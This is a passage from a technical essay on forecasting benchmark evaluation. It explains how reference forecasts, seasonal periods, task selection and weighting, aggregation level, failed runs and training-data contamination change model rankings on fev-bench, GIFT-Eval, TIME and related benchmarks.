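F wins the task when the seasonal period is one week, and G wins when it is one day. The forecasts are the same, but the period determines how much each series counts. The win rate therefore changes too, even though it uses no reference forecast. In a task with a single series, the period cannot affect the order because the scale cancels.

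A reference with an error near zero makes every relative error on that task very large. The methods keep their order until their ratios reach the cap of 100, where they tie. If the reference's error is exactly zero, as can happen with a product that sells nothing for months, the ratio is undefined. Davydenko and Fildes therefore require every series to have a positive reference error.

### The seasonal period sets the strength of the reference

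Benchmarks usually set one $m$ per sampling frequency, because inspecting thousands of series by hand is impractical. fev-bench, for example, uses 12 for monthly data. A rule for GIFT-Eval must cover ten frequencies, from ten-second to yearly data. Even a fixed rule can give different results on different computers. Shchur and colleagues warn that changes in pandas, a Python library for data tables, can alter the frequency that software infers, and therefore $m$ and the MASE.

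No seasonal period is a good default for weekly data. A period of 52 matches a yearly cycle, but the series in fev-bench's weekly solar power task have only 52 observations, so no observation has a counterpart one year earlier. A period of 4 roughly matches a month, but the mismatch soon accumulates because a month has 4.35 weeks on average. A period of 1 makes the seasonal-naive forecast the same as the last-value forecast.

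A seasonal-naive reference is weak when the series has no seasonal pattern. Suppose a daily series moves by independent random steps, as exchange rates roughly do. No method can be expected to beat repeating the last value, whose typical error grows with the square root of the number of days ahead. Over a seven-day horizon, this last-value forecast has an average error of 1.93 times the typical one-day step. A seasonal-naive forecast with $m = 7$ uses the value from seven days before the target date, so its error is $\sqrt{7} = 2.65$ times the step. The last-value forecast therefore has a skill of 27% over seven days, and 62% over one day, even though it only repeats the latest observation.

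The choice of reference forecast matters for benchmarks such as TimesX (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*), which is built from weekly search trends, daily commodity prices and daily exchange rates. A seasonal-naive baseline with a weekly period may suit some daily data, but it makes a positive skill score easy to achieve on financial prices.

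Cumulative counts are another case where the last value is the stronger reference. They cannot fall unless someone revises them, so the latest value is always at least as close to the future as an older one. fev-bench has three tasks with cumulative COVID-19 counts. Over all 100 tasks, the last-value forecast's MASE is 17% higher than the seasonal-naive forecast's, but their average win rates are similar, at 18.2% and 20.0%. The seasonal-naive forecast's lower MASE probably comes mostly from large gains on strongly seasonal tasks.

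### Series with several seasonal cycles

A seasonal-naive forecast can repeat only one cycle, even if the series has several. The documentation of the forecasting software company Nixtla lists weekly and yearly periods of 7 and 365.25 for daily data, and daily, weekly and yearly periods of 24, 168 and 8,766 for hourly data. Because 365.25 is not a whole number, a forecaster repeating the yearly cycle in daily data can look back 365 days, which keeps the date, or 364 days, which keeps the day of the week.

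For hourly data, the seasonal-naive forecast usually has a period of 24 hours, but electricity demand also differs between weekdays and weekends. Suppose that repeating a day of the same type (weekday or weekend) gives an average error of 4 megawatts, and repeating a day of the other type gives 20. Suppose also that a method forecasts the next 168 hours with an average error of 3 megawatts.

| Reference | Reference error, starting after Friday | Method's skill | Reference error, starting after Sunday | Method's skill |
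|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last day ($m=24$) | 8.6 | 65% | 15.4 | 81% |
| Repeat the last week ($m=168$) | 4.0 | 25% | 4.0 | 25% |

With $m = 24$, the reference repeats Friday's values through the weekend if the test begins on Saturday, or Sunday's values through the working week if it begins on Monday. The method's skill therefore depends on the day of the week the test begins, even though its forecasts are equally accurate.

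Rolling evaluation may not average this effect out. fev-bench uses a 168-hour (one-week) horizon for many hourly energy tasks. If a benchmark spaces its cutoffs exactly one such horizon apart, they all fall on the same day of the week, so adding more does not help.

On a series with no weekly cycle, a period of 168 weakens the reference in the same way as in the exchange-rate example, because the forecast for tomorrow uses week-old data.

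### Weak and strong references

WhatIf-Bench uses the last value as its reference because that forecast is the same for two kinds of future. In a "Replay" future, the planned change repeats settings from the series' history, while in a "Novel" future the settings go beyond anything in the history. Linear regression has a skill of 49.0% against the last value on Replay futures, but −6.7% on Novel futures.

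Changing the reference does not affect the order of methods on one set of tasks, apart from the exceptions above. It can affect how one method's results compare across two sets, because each set has its own $g_{\text{ref}}$ and the two values do not cancel. The table shows skill on the quantile measure. The figures against linear regression come from the conversion formula and are approximate.

| Model | Reference | Replay | Novel | Drop |
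|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Last value | 84.8% | 50.3% | 34.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Linear regression | 70% | 53% | 17 points |
| XGBoost | Last value | 65.0% | 6.7% | 58.3 points |
| XGBoost | Linear regression | 31% | 13% | 19 points |

Ashok and colleagues find that forecasting models score much worse in unfamiliar settings when the reference forecast is the last value. Many of them hold up well when the reference is linear regression, because linear regression also gets worse in those settings. With that reference, the drop disappears entirely for several specialised models, including TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2. The finding that models struggle with unfamiliar settings therefore depends partly on the choice of reference.

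The measured effect of adding planned changes also depends on the reference. On Novel futures, the models' skill against the last value falls sharply as the number of simultaneous changes rises from one to five. Against linear regression, the specialised models' skill falls little or not at all, because linear regression's skill against the last value also drops, from 12.1% to −49.8%.

Ashok and colleagues prefer the last value as the main reference because its strength varies less between groups of tasks. This is reasonable, but the strength still varies. The last-value forecast is the same for Replay and Novel futures, but its error is usually larger on Novel futures because more extreme settings move the system further from its last value. The larger reference error raises every method's skill on Novel futures, so the drop in skill from Replay to Novel futures understates how much the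 models' errors grow.

A score above zero means more when the reference is strong. In WhatIf-Bench, a plain XGBoost model that sees only the planned changes and no past values of the series has a skill of 42.9% against a forecast that repeats the last value. A new model with a skill of 40% against the same reference would sound impressive but be less accurate than this XGBoost model, which takes only a few lines of code.

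A strong reference is also harder to specify. Ashok and colleagues tried several versions of XGBoost with different inputs, and the best had a skill of 51.6% relative to seasonal naive. They selected it on the test data, so comparing it with other models is not fair. Chronos-2, with a skill of 50.8%, would score about 14% against the plain version of XGBoost and −2% against the best one, so "skill relative to XGBoost" is ambiguous unless the version is given.

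Complex references can also fail to produce a forecast. In the fev-bench comparison, AutoARIMA exceeded the six-hour time limit on four tasks. If it were the reference, computing relative errors on those tasks would require a substitute forecast. The seasonal-naive forecast had no such failures and is easy to reproduce once the period is known. These are strong reasons to keep it as the main reference and report a more accurate one alongside it.

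### Reading a 40% skill score

If a paper reports that a new method has a skill score of 40% with SQL on the 100 fev-bench tasks, the score is hard to interpret without a description of the reference forecast.

| Reference behind the 40% | Equivalent skill against seasonal naive | Comparison with published models |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 12.8% | Below AutoARIMA (21.3%) |
| Seasonal naive | 40.0% | Level with FlowState (39.9%) |
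| AutoARIMA | 52.8% | Above Chronos-2 (47.3%) |

Depending on the reference forecast, a method with a 40% skill score could be worse than a standard statistical model or better than all 21 methods in the original fev-bench comparison. The error measure also affects how scores convert between references. With MASE, 40% against the naive forecast is equivalent to 30.0% against the seasonal-naive forecast, which is TiRex's score. With SQL, the equivalent is much lower because the naive forecast's poor quantiles make it easier to beat.

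When the reference is a seasonal-naive forecast, a reader also needs to know the seasonal period for each frequency, how the forecast's quantiles were constructed, and which tasks were used. The most useful addition is a table that includes several simple methods, as Shchur and colleagues provide, because a reader who prefers another reference from the table can then convert all the scores with one division per method.

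## How the choice of tasks affects rankings

Adding, removing or reweighting tasks can reverse a ranking even if every forecast stays the same. In the four-task example, method B leads method A on skill score only because of the yearly output task. The reference forecast, by contrast, usually cancels out when a benchmark compares two methods.

| Tasks | Skill of A | Skill of B | A's win rate against B |
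|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 18.1% | 31.8% | 75% |
| Without yearly output | 33.1% | 24.4% | 100% |
| All four, plus five copies of hourly load | 37.7% | 36.5% | 89% |

Dropping yearly output puts A ahead of B, and so does adding five tasks identical to hourly load. Adding only four would tie the two methods at 36.0%. The four original tasks can form 15 different benchmarks of one or more tasks. B leads on skill in all eight that include yearly output, and A leads in the other seven.

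A benchmark can also give each task $i$ its own weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one. The skill score is then a weighted geometric mean:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{R} w_i \ln\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{E_i}{E_i^{\text{ref}}};\ 0.01,\ 100\right)\right).$$

Suppose yearly output has weight $w$ and the other three tasks share the rest equally. B has the higher skill score if $w$ is above about 10%, but it wins the head-to-head comparison only if $w$ is above 50%. For any weight in between, the two measures give different rankings.

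### What equal weight per task means

Benchmarks usually give every task the same weight, which is also a choice. In fev-bench, the hourly ERCOT task has eight series and the daily M5 task has 30,490, so one ERCOT series has about 3,800 times as much influence as one M5 series. Weighting every series equally would not be neutral either, because the three M5 tasks would have about 70% of the total weight, and retail as a whole about 95%. GIFT-Eval has a similar imbalance, with economics and finance supplying about 100,000 of its 144,000 series but only six of its 97 tasks.

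A dataset that appears in several of a benchmark's tasks counts several times in the ranking. GIFT-Eval keeps the established horizons for well-known datasets such as M4, the data of a large forecasting competition. For most other datasets it can set three horizons, where the medium one is 10 times as long as the short one and the long one is 15 times as long. Of the 97 tasks, 55 have short horizons, 21 medium and 21 long. Energy supplies 16 of the 55 combinations of dataset and frequency but 32 of the 97 tasks. Economics, healthcare and sales together supply 15 combinations and 15 tasks, because each of their combinations has one horizon, so their share falls from 27% of the combinations to 15% of the tasks.

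In Aksu and colleagues' original results, the repeated horizons determined which model ranked first. The table shows the average ranks of Moirai-Large, a pretrained model, and PatchTST, a neural network that they trained separately for each task. Newer models have since ranked above both.

| Horizon | Tasks | Moirai-Large | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 55 | **5.40** | 6.87 |
| Medium | 21 | 6.76 | **4.00** |
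| Long | 21 | 6.76 | **4.43** |
| All | 97 | 5.99 | **5.72** |

Counting each combination only once, at its short horizon, would have put Moirai-Large first and PatchTST fifth among the models in the paper's main tables. The longer horizons added information, because the two models performed so differently on them. But a reader who forecasts only a few steps ahead would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking.

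Shchur and colleagues object that repeating a dataset at several horizons creates correlated tasks that add little insight, so fev-bench uses one horizon per dataset. However, it repeats some datasets at different frequencies. ERCOT and ETT, a dataset from electricity transformers, each appear at four frequencies, and M5 appears at three. By a count of the task list, 61 of the 100 tasks use data that also appear at another frequency. These tasks differ, because a monthly total behaves differently from an hourly load, but they are still related, since an unusual summer in Texas would affect ERCOT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly series.

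### How three benchmarks choose their tasks

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduce a third benchmark, TIME, in *It's TIME*. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly reuse the same old datasets, so they collected 50 that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, from sources including government portals, industrial partners and forecasting competitions.

| | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
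|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| Datasets, counting each frequency separately | 55 | 50 | 96 |
| Horizons per dataset | Up to 3 | Up to 3 | 1 |
| Tasks with covariates | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Energy datasets | 16 | 4 | 26 |
| Nature datasets | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Retail datasets | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Cloud computing datasets | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The three benchmarks also set horizons differently. GIFT-Eval multiplies a short horizon by fixed factors, while fev-bench's horizons are meant to be realistic, such as 168 hours for energy demand. For TIME, Qiao and colleagues used a language model to help set horizons according to how people would use each forecast. They give high-frequency datasets three horizons and low-frequency or short ones only one.

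Qiao and colleagues also filter their data. A statistical test flags series that look like pure noise, and a correlation check flags series that nearly duplicate each other. People then decide which series to remove. For example, they may remove near-identical records of neighbouring car parks but keep economic indicators that move together, because that link is part of how an economy works.

Filtering a benchmark for quality also changes its scores. Expected skill cannot exceed about 29% on pure seasonal noise, so removing such series raises the skill that good methods can reach. It also widens the differences between methods. On TIME's weakly seasonal series, most pretrained models have a MASE of around 0.7 relative to the seasonal-naive forecast, close to the limit of 0.707 for pure noise. They differ much more on strongly seasonal series.

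Despite these differences, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex led on TIME, and they were also the top three in the original fev-bench comparison. This is good evidence that they were the strongest general models of their generation, because the two benchmarks weight nature, retail and cloud data very differently. The agreement is weaker evidence about the order of these three or the ranking of the models below them.

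### Reweighting fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues tested whether their own ranking depends on the most common kinds of task. They divided the tasks into $G$ groups and gave each group the same total weight. A task in a group with $n_g$ tasks then has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G\, n_g}.$$

One weighting counts each of seven domains equally, and another counts each of six frequency groups equally. The frequency groups contain 24 tasks at intervals of minutes, 22 hourly, 20 daily, 17 weekly, 8 monthly, and 9 quarterly or yearly. With equal weight per frequency group, a monthly task therefore counts three times as much as a task at minute intervals. With equal weight per domain, each of the five nature tasks counts about five times as much as each of the 26 energy tasks.

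| Method | Win rate, equal tasks | Win rate, equal frequencies | Win rate, equal domains | Skill, equal tasks | Skill, equal frequencies | Skill, equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 47.3% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 42.6% | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 77.4% | 80.2% | 42.2% | 39.0% | 41.3% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.5% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 40.8% | 37.2% | 39.9% |
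| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 41.5% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| TFT | 51.4% | 45.5% | 48.7% | 32.2% | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 52.7% | 47.6% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 21.5% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 31.8% | 33.0% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 20.6% |

Shchur and colleagues call the ranking nearly identical under all three weightings. The top three places stay the same on both measures, but lower places change. When frequencies have equal weight, the statistical ensemble moves above TFT on win rate, 52.7% to 45.5%, and above CatBoost on skill score. When domains have equal weight, TabPFN-TS moves above Toto-1.0 on win rate but below it on skill score.

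Across the 12 methods in the published comparison, the ranking that weights tasks equally and the one that weights frequencies equally have a rank correlation of 0.98 on both measures. A correlation this high can hide changes that matter to a user, because it mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as Chronos-2 against the seasonal-naive forecast. The published comparison also omits nine of the 21 methods, including four with win rates between 41% and 48%. The ensemble's seven-point rise probably moved it past some of these as well.

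The skill scores also depend on the weighting. When each frequency counts equally, Chronos-2's skill drops from 47.3% to 44.1% and TFT's drops by more than five percentage points, so these models gain less over the seasonal-naive forecast on low-frequency data.

### A subset of 20 tasks

fev-bench-mini, a 20-task version of fev-bench, lets developers test changes to a model more quickly. Shchur and colleagues chose its tasks to keep a variety of domains, horizons and covariates, and report that its overall ranking agrees with the full benchmark's.

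The rankings of the 21 methods by SQL skill on the full benchmark and on the subset have a rank correlation of 0.99, but some of the top positions change. TabPFN-TS rises from fourth on the full benchmark, with a skill of 41.5%, to second on the subset, with 47.6%, while TiRex falls from second to fourth. On the 80 tasks outside the subset, TabPFN-TS must therefore have a skill of about 40%, behind TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, which both have about 42%.

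Two of the subset's 20 tasks come from the Rossmann data, where covariates can help TabPFN-TS a lot. These two tasks have 10% of the weight in the subset and 2% in the full benchmark, which may explain part of the rise. The subset also has no monthly or quarterly tasks, while the full benchmark has 13, so a developer who forecasts monthly sales would learn little from the subset.

### Choosing datasets that favour a method

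Many papers that introduce forecasting models test them on only three to six datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how much freedom this gives researchers, using seven classical models and six based on neural networks. The paper reports 13 datasets but lists 14, because the competition datasets M3 and M4 appear as monthly, quarterly and yearly data.

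The study ranked the models by symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. It repeated the ranking on subsets of one to six datasets and recorded each model's best rank.

| Datasets chosen | Models that could come first | Models that could come in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
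| 6 | – | 10 of 13 (77%) |

The ranks of two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranged from 1st to 13th across individual datasets. Informer could come first on up to five favourably chosen datasets, and TCN on six. Exponential smoothing had one of the two best median ranks, and its ranks were more consistent. Roque and colleagues estimate that the risk of naming the wrong model as best falls by about 40% when models are tested on six datasets instead of three.

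The 46% is an upper limit on what selection can achieve. It means at least one favourable choice of datasets exists for six of the 13 models, not that 46% of published winners are wrong. Someone with the results for all 14 entries can try 1,001 sets of four, while an honest researcher usually chooses datasets before seeing any results. But Roque and colleagues also count accidental selection as cherry-picking, and a researcher who tries several sets of datasets and publishes the one that worked best may not notice they are doing it.

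Selecting tasks makes it easier to promote a method with uneven results than one that is slightly better than average everywhere. In the four-task example, A can look better than B on a selection of up to three tasks because A fails only on yearly output.

### Totals and individual customers

A task also depends on the level of aggregation. A company can use the same records to forecast its total sales, the sales of each region or the sales to each customer. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) shows that this choice can move a method from among the best in the ranking to among the worst.

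A study by employees of Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site jobs, compared 24 forecasting methods and a plain seasonal-naive forecast. It used the monthly value of completed work for 5,779 business customers from January 2021 to July 2026, but only 1,887 of them had enough history to be scored. The study focused on the method the company uses, which takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

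| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series scored | 1 | 1,887 |
| Cutoff dates | 22 | 8 |
| Rank of the company's method | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Rank with the same 19 methods and 8 cutoffs | 2nd of 19 | 17th of 19 |

Islam and Mohammed compared the same 19 methods on the market total and on individual customers, leaving out methods that learn from many series at once and so cannot run on a single total. They also checked whether the error measure or the weighting of customers explained the difference in rankings. Ranking the methods on the market total by the error measure used for customers moved the company's method up to first. Weighting customers by how much they spend moved it only from 23rd to 20th of 25. Most of the difference therefore comes from the level of the data.

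In a typical month, the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Individual customers' random ups and downs largely cancel in the total, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 customers each spend an amount that rises by 2 a year, plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 30. One forecast repeats last year's value, and another averages the last five years.

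| Typical error (root mean square) | Last year's value | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | 42 | **33** |
| Total of all 100 customers | **469** | 684 |

For one customer, averaging helps because it smooths out random variation. The total varies only 10 times as much as one customer but grows 100 times as much. The five-year average lags behind that growth, so last year's value is a more accurate forecast.

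To see what happens between the two levels, Islam and Mohammed then sorted the 5,779 customers by size into groups, added up each group's spending and ranked the 19 methods on the group totals. The last column shows the share of group series with smooth demand, meaning regular purchases of similar size.

| Groups | Customers per group | Rank by median percentage error | Rank by mean scaled error | Average-rank position | Smooth series |
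|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 27% |

Most of the fall in rank happens between one group and five, although each of the five groups still has more than a thousand customers. When the groups are random instead of sorted by size, the rank by percentage error falls more slowly, from 2nd to 6th, 10th, 15th and 16th. Sorting by size puts small, irregular customers together, while random groups usually include some large, steady ones.

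The curve is least certain at its start. The market total is a single series with only about 20 tests, so the company's method ranks first, second or fifth on it, depending on the error measure and the cutoffs.

A repeat of the experiment used monthly totals from Walmart's public M5 data and seven simple methods, including last year's value adjusted for momentum.

| Level of the M5 data | Series | Rank of last year's value with momentum |
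|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 1st of 7 |
| States | 3 | 1st of 7 |
| Stores | 10 | 1st of 7 |
| Product categories in each store | 30 | 4th of 7 |
| Departments in each store | 70 | 4th of 7 |
| Products in each store | 30,490 | 7th of 7 |

With five pretrained models added to the comparison, the method ranked second of 12 on total sales and last on individual products. FlowState ranked first on total sales, and a simple smoothing method ranked first on individual products.

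The pattern is weaker if individual series are already smooth. On 304 series of Australian tourism data, the same method went from first of seven on the national total to last on individual series, but only one of the six other methods was clearly better there. The direction can also differ. In the M5 competition itself, the best entries beat the simple benchmarks by the most on high-level totals and by only a few per cent on individual products. Those entries were trained on all the series together, so the result depends on which methods are compared as well as on the level of aggregation.

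If the company's method in this study were the baseline, a skill score based on average errors would be positive for one of the 18 other methods on the market total and for 22 of the 24 others on individual customers. A seasonal-naive forecast can therefore look easy to beat on a benchmark of individual products and hard to beat on one of national totals. fev-bench includes both kinds of task, since its M5 tasks score single products in single stores and its US economic tasks include national indicators.

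### Totals within a task and across a benchmark

TIME's rankings also depend on how scores are averaged, even when the data are fixed. Its main ranking takes a geometric mean of task averages, as fev-bench does. Qiao and colleagues got different rankings when they grouped individual series from the whole benchmark by their properties and took the geometric mean over the series in each group. They leave open which method is better.

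Pooling series from the whole benchmark gives more weight to datasets with many series and replaces the arithmetic mean within each dataset with a geometric mean.

### Fixed weights and separate results

One remedy is to choose the tasks and their weights before seeing any results. Weighting tasks by group can also limit the effect of repeated data. In the four-task example with five extra copies of hourly load, giving each of the four frequencies equal weight restores the original scores of 18.1% for A and 31.8% for B. The same weighting could apply to datasets, so that four ERCOT tasks together count as one.

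Someone still has to define the groups when tasks are balanced by group. Balancing fev-bench by domain gives each nature task five times the weight of an energy task, although nobody has shown that nature forecasts matter more. Readers can choose their own weights if a public benchmark publishes each method's error on each task.

Another remedy is to report results separately for different kinds of series. Islam and Mohammed advise researchers to state the level of the data before naming a winner, and to split results by how regular demand is. In their customer data, a neural network called DeepAR won overall but led in only two of the four demand classes, and two other methods led in one each. Qiao and colleagues found that Chronos-2 led on TIME's stationary series, whose statistical properties stay roughly constant, while TimesFM-2.5 led on the non-stationary ones. Toto came third on the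 non-stationary series and sixth on the stationary ones.

Separate results for each group are less reliable because they use fewer tasks. fev-bench has only four yearly tasks and five nature tasks, so one unusual dataset can decide the winner in either group. More tables also give developers more chances to find one that their model leads. Benchmark designers should therefore fix the groups in advance, and developers should report results for all of them.

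### Choosing a smaller set that preserves the ranking

Running every model on every dataset takes a lot of computation, so researchers would like a small set of datasets that ranks the models the same way as the full set. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tests ways to choose such a set without using the models' results. The tests cover time series classification (assigning each series to a category), recommender systems and language tasks, but not forecasting.

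One method of choosing datasets describes each one by a list of numerical features. It starts with the dataset farthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. The resulting set is varied and rarely includes near-duplicates.

For classification, the best strategy chose five of 112 datasets and ranked the 35 methods almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Random choice also did well, averaging a rank correlation of about 0.92 over sets of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with about 0.95 for the best strategy. The table shows how many datasets a typical strategy needed for a correlation of 0.90. The cautious figure is for an unlucky draw, at the bad end of the confidence interval.

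| Field | Datasets in full benchmark | Needed on average | Needed in an unlucky draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series classification | 112 | 5 | 11 |
| Language tasks | 57 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 15 | More than 20 |

For recommender systems, no strategy for choosing tasks beat random choice on rank correlation. Gusev and Zaytsev conclude that choosing tasks by their features works only if those features reflect how models will perform. For forecasting, features such as the strength of the trend and seasonality are natural candidates, but their study did not test them.

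A ranking can be good overall and still put the wrong model first. On the language tasks, the farthest-first strategies had higher rank correlations than random choice but a lower mean reciprocal rank, which usually reflects how high a list places the best item. Mean reciprocal rank averaged about 0.44 for one of these strategies and 0.64 for random sets. A small set of tasks is therefore safer for checking whether a change improves a model during development than for deciding which of several close models is best.

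## Missing, failed and contaminated results

A single method can also lack a usable result on a task. Its program may crash or exceed a time limit, or its team may join a live competition late or skip a round. The developers may have trained the model on the test data, which makes its score meaningless. How the organisers handle these gaps in the table of errors can change the ranking.

Suppose that in the four-task example, method A crashes on yearly output, where its forecast would have had a MASE of 3.00. The first row of the table shows the scores with that forecast, and the other rows show the scores under four ways of handling the crash.

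| A's result on yearly output | Skill of A | Skill of B | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes | 18.1% | 31.8% | 75% | 75% |
| A gets the seasonal-naive score | 26.0% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 75% |
| Task dropped for A only | 33.1% | 31.8% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Task dropped for everyone | 33.1% | 24.4% | 100% | 66.7% |
| A gets B's score | 37.8% | 31.8% | 95.8% | 70.8% |

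A does better by crashing than by finishing, however the organisers handle the crash. Replacing its missing result with the seasonal-naive score helps A the least, but it still raises A's skill by 8 points and puts A ahead of B on average win rate, because A's own forecast was worse than the seasonal-naive one. The same rule penalises a method that would have beaten the baseline. If B crashed on yearly output instead, its skill would fall from 31.8% to 18.9%.

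Dropping the task for A alone puts A ahead of B on skill, but A's score then comes from three tasks and B's from four. The task left out of A's score is the one on which B did best.

### Failed runs in fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues give a failed run the seasonal-naive score. This makes practical sense because a company whose model crashes still needs a forecast and can always repeat last season's figures. Five of their 21 methods failed on at least one task, with 15 failures in total. The statistical ensemble and AutoARIMA each exceeded the six-hour limit on four tasks, and AutoETS did so on three. DeepAR produced invalid numbers during training on three tasks, and TabPFN-TS ran out of memory on one.

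These failures hardly affect the scores. The statistical ensemble's skill on SQL is 20.7% over all 100 tasks, so it must be about 21.5% on the 96 it finished. The failures raise AutoETS's score, because it is worse than the seasonal-naive forecast on average. Its skill is −26.8% over all tasks and about −27.7% on the 97 it finished.

The failure counts don't include cutoffs that leave a neural network with too little training data. The benchmark uses the seasonal-naive forecast for those cutoffs, so some TFT and PatchTST forecasts may be seasonal-naive even though neither model has a recorded failure.

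### Contaminated tasks

All the datasets in fev-bench come from public sources, and developers train pretrained models on large public collections, so a model's training data can include benchmark data. Training on the test period directly inflates a model's accuracy. Training only on the earlier part of a test series is a milder problem, but the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model forecasts series it has never seen.

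Shchur and colleagues require developers of pretrained models to report, for each fev-bench task, whether they trained on any part of the dataset at the same frequency. If they did, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with Chronos-Bolt's. When fev-bench came out, Chronos-Bolt was the strongest model that forecasts each series separately and had no training overlap with the benchmark. The rule replaced 28 of Moirai-2.0's 100 scores, 10 of TimesFM-2.5's, eight each for FlowState and Toto-1.0, and one each for TiRex and Sundial.

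The authors also considered dropping the tasks. If they were dropped only for the contaminated model, models would be scored on different sets of tasks. Dropping them for everyone would keep the scores comparable, but every contaminated submission would permanently remove tasks from the benchmark. Replacing the contaminated results avoids both problems, and it discourages developers from training on the benchmark without penalizing disclosure too heavily.

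To check the rule, Shchur and colleagues dropped the 10 tasks reported as contaminated for at least one model and recomputed the scores on the other 90. They left out Moirai-2.0 because including it would have meant dropping too many tasks. The ranking of the 11 methods compared stayed the same on both measures.

| Method | Win rate, 100 tasks | Win rate, 90 clean tasks | Skill, 100 tasks | Skill, 90 clean tasks |
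|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.3% | 90.8% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 83.2% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.9% | 81.2% | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| Toto-1.0 | 73.2% | 73.7% | 40.8% | 41.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 68.1% | 68.1% | 38.9% | 39.3% |

The check supports the ranking in general, but it gives no information about Moirai-2.0, the model that the rule affects most. It also shows that replacement can affect the gap between models with similar scores. TimesFM-2.5 trails TiRex by 0.4 points of skill on all tasks but by only 0.1 on the clean ones. On the 10 dropped tasks, the table implies a skill of about 50% for Chronos-2 and about 35% for Chronos-Bolt, whose scores replaced those of TimesFM-2.5 on all ten.

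As new models get further ahead of Chronos-Bolt, honestly reporting contamination lowers their scores by more. TimesFM-3 has a skill of 49.0%, and each contaminated task of average difficulty would lower it by about 0.09 points. Ten such tasks would lower it by 0.9 points, which is its whole lead over ChakraTS. The rule can also reward contamination. A developer whose model does worse than Chronos-Bolt on a few tasks would gain by training on them and reporting it, just as A gains in the last row of the first table.

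The rule depends on what developers report, and its definition of contamination is narrow. A model trained on hourly ERCOT data still counts as uncontaminated on the daily ERCOT task, although the daily values come from the same records. Shchur and colleagues see no better option for a public benchmark, because identifying a finished model's training data is an unsolved research problem.

### Forecasts registered before the outcome

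A live benchmark prevents contamination by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes such a platform and explains why disclosing training data does not reveal all contamination. A model trained on a city's bus passenger counts may forecast its metro counts for the same months unusually well, because the same events affected both, yet its developers could truthfully report that they never used the metro data.

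In each round, TS-Arena gives participants the history up to the present and closes submissions before the next observation arrives. For data at 15-minute intervals, participants have about 14 minutes to respond. The platform runs 14 such challenges, all on energy data, with horizons of one or three days.

Shchur and colleagues object that live benchmarks are a poor tool for improving a model because developers may have to wait months for the outcomes. The delay depends on the forecast horizon. TS-Arena can score a round within days, but a 12-month forecast takes a year to check.

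Live benchmarks have many more gaps than fixed ones because new models join over time and older ones miss rounds. Giving each missing forecast the baseline's score would penalise a model mainly for joining late.

### The weighted interval score

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemic forecasters developed a method for scoring incomplete sets of forecasts. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It collected weekly forecasts from academic, government and industry teams, who chose which places to cover and when to take part.

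The hub asked for 23 quantiles of each forecast of deaths and scored them with the weighted interval score (WIS):

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_{q_k}\!\left(y, \hat{y}^{(q_k)}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the quantile loss used in SQL and $K$ is the number of quantile levels. Unlike SQL, WIS averages the losses and stays in units of deaths.

The name comes from another way of writing the same quantity. Each pair of quantiles, such as 0.25 and 0.75, forms a prediction interval, which is scored by its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. For an interval with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, the penalty is $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The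 width is 20 and the penalty is 4 × 10 = 40, so the interval score is 60. The quantile losses at the two ends are 15 each, and their sum of 30 is the interval score multiplied by $\alpha = 0.5$.

Because WIS is in units of deaths, a team's plain average depends heavily on which forecasts it submitted. A team that forecast only in quiet weeks would have a low average even without any skill. Cramer and colleagues left territories such as Guam out of their overall averages because models often correctly predicted few or no deaths there, which would have made the teams that covered them look better.

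### Ratios on shared forecasts

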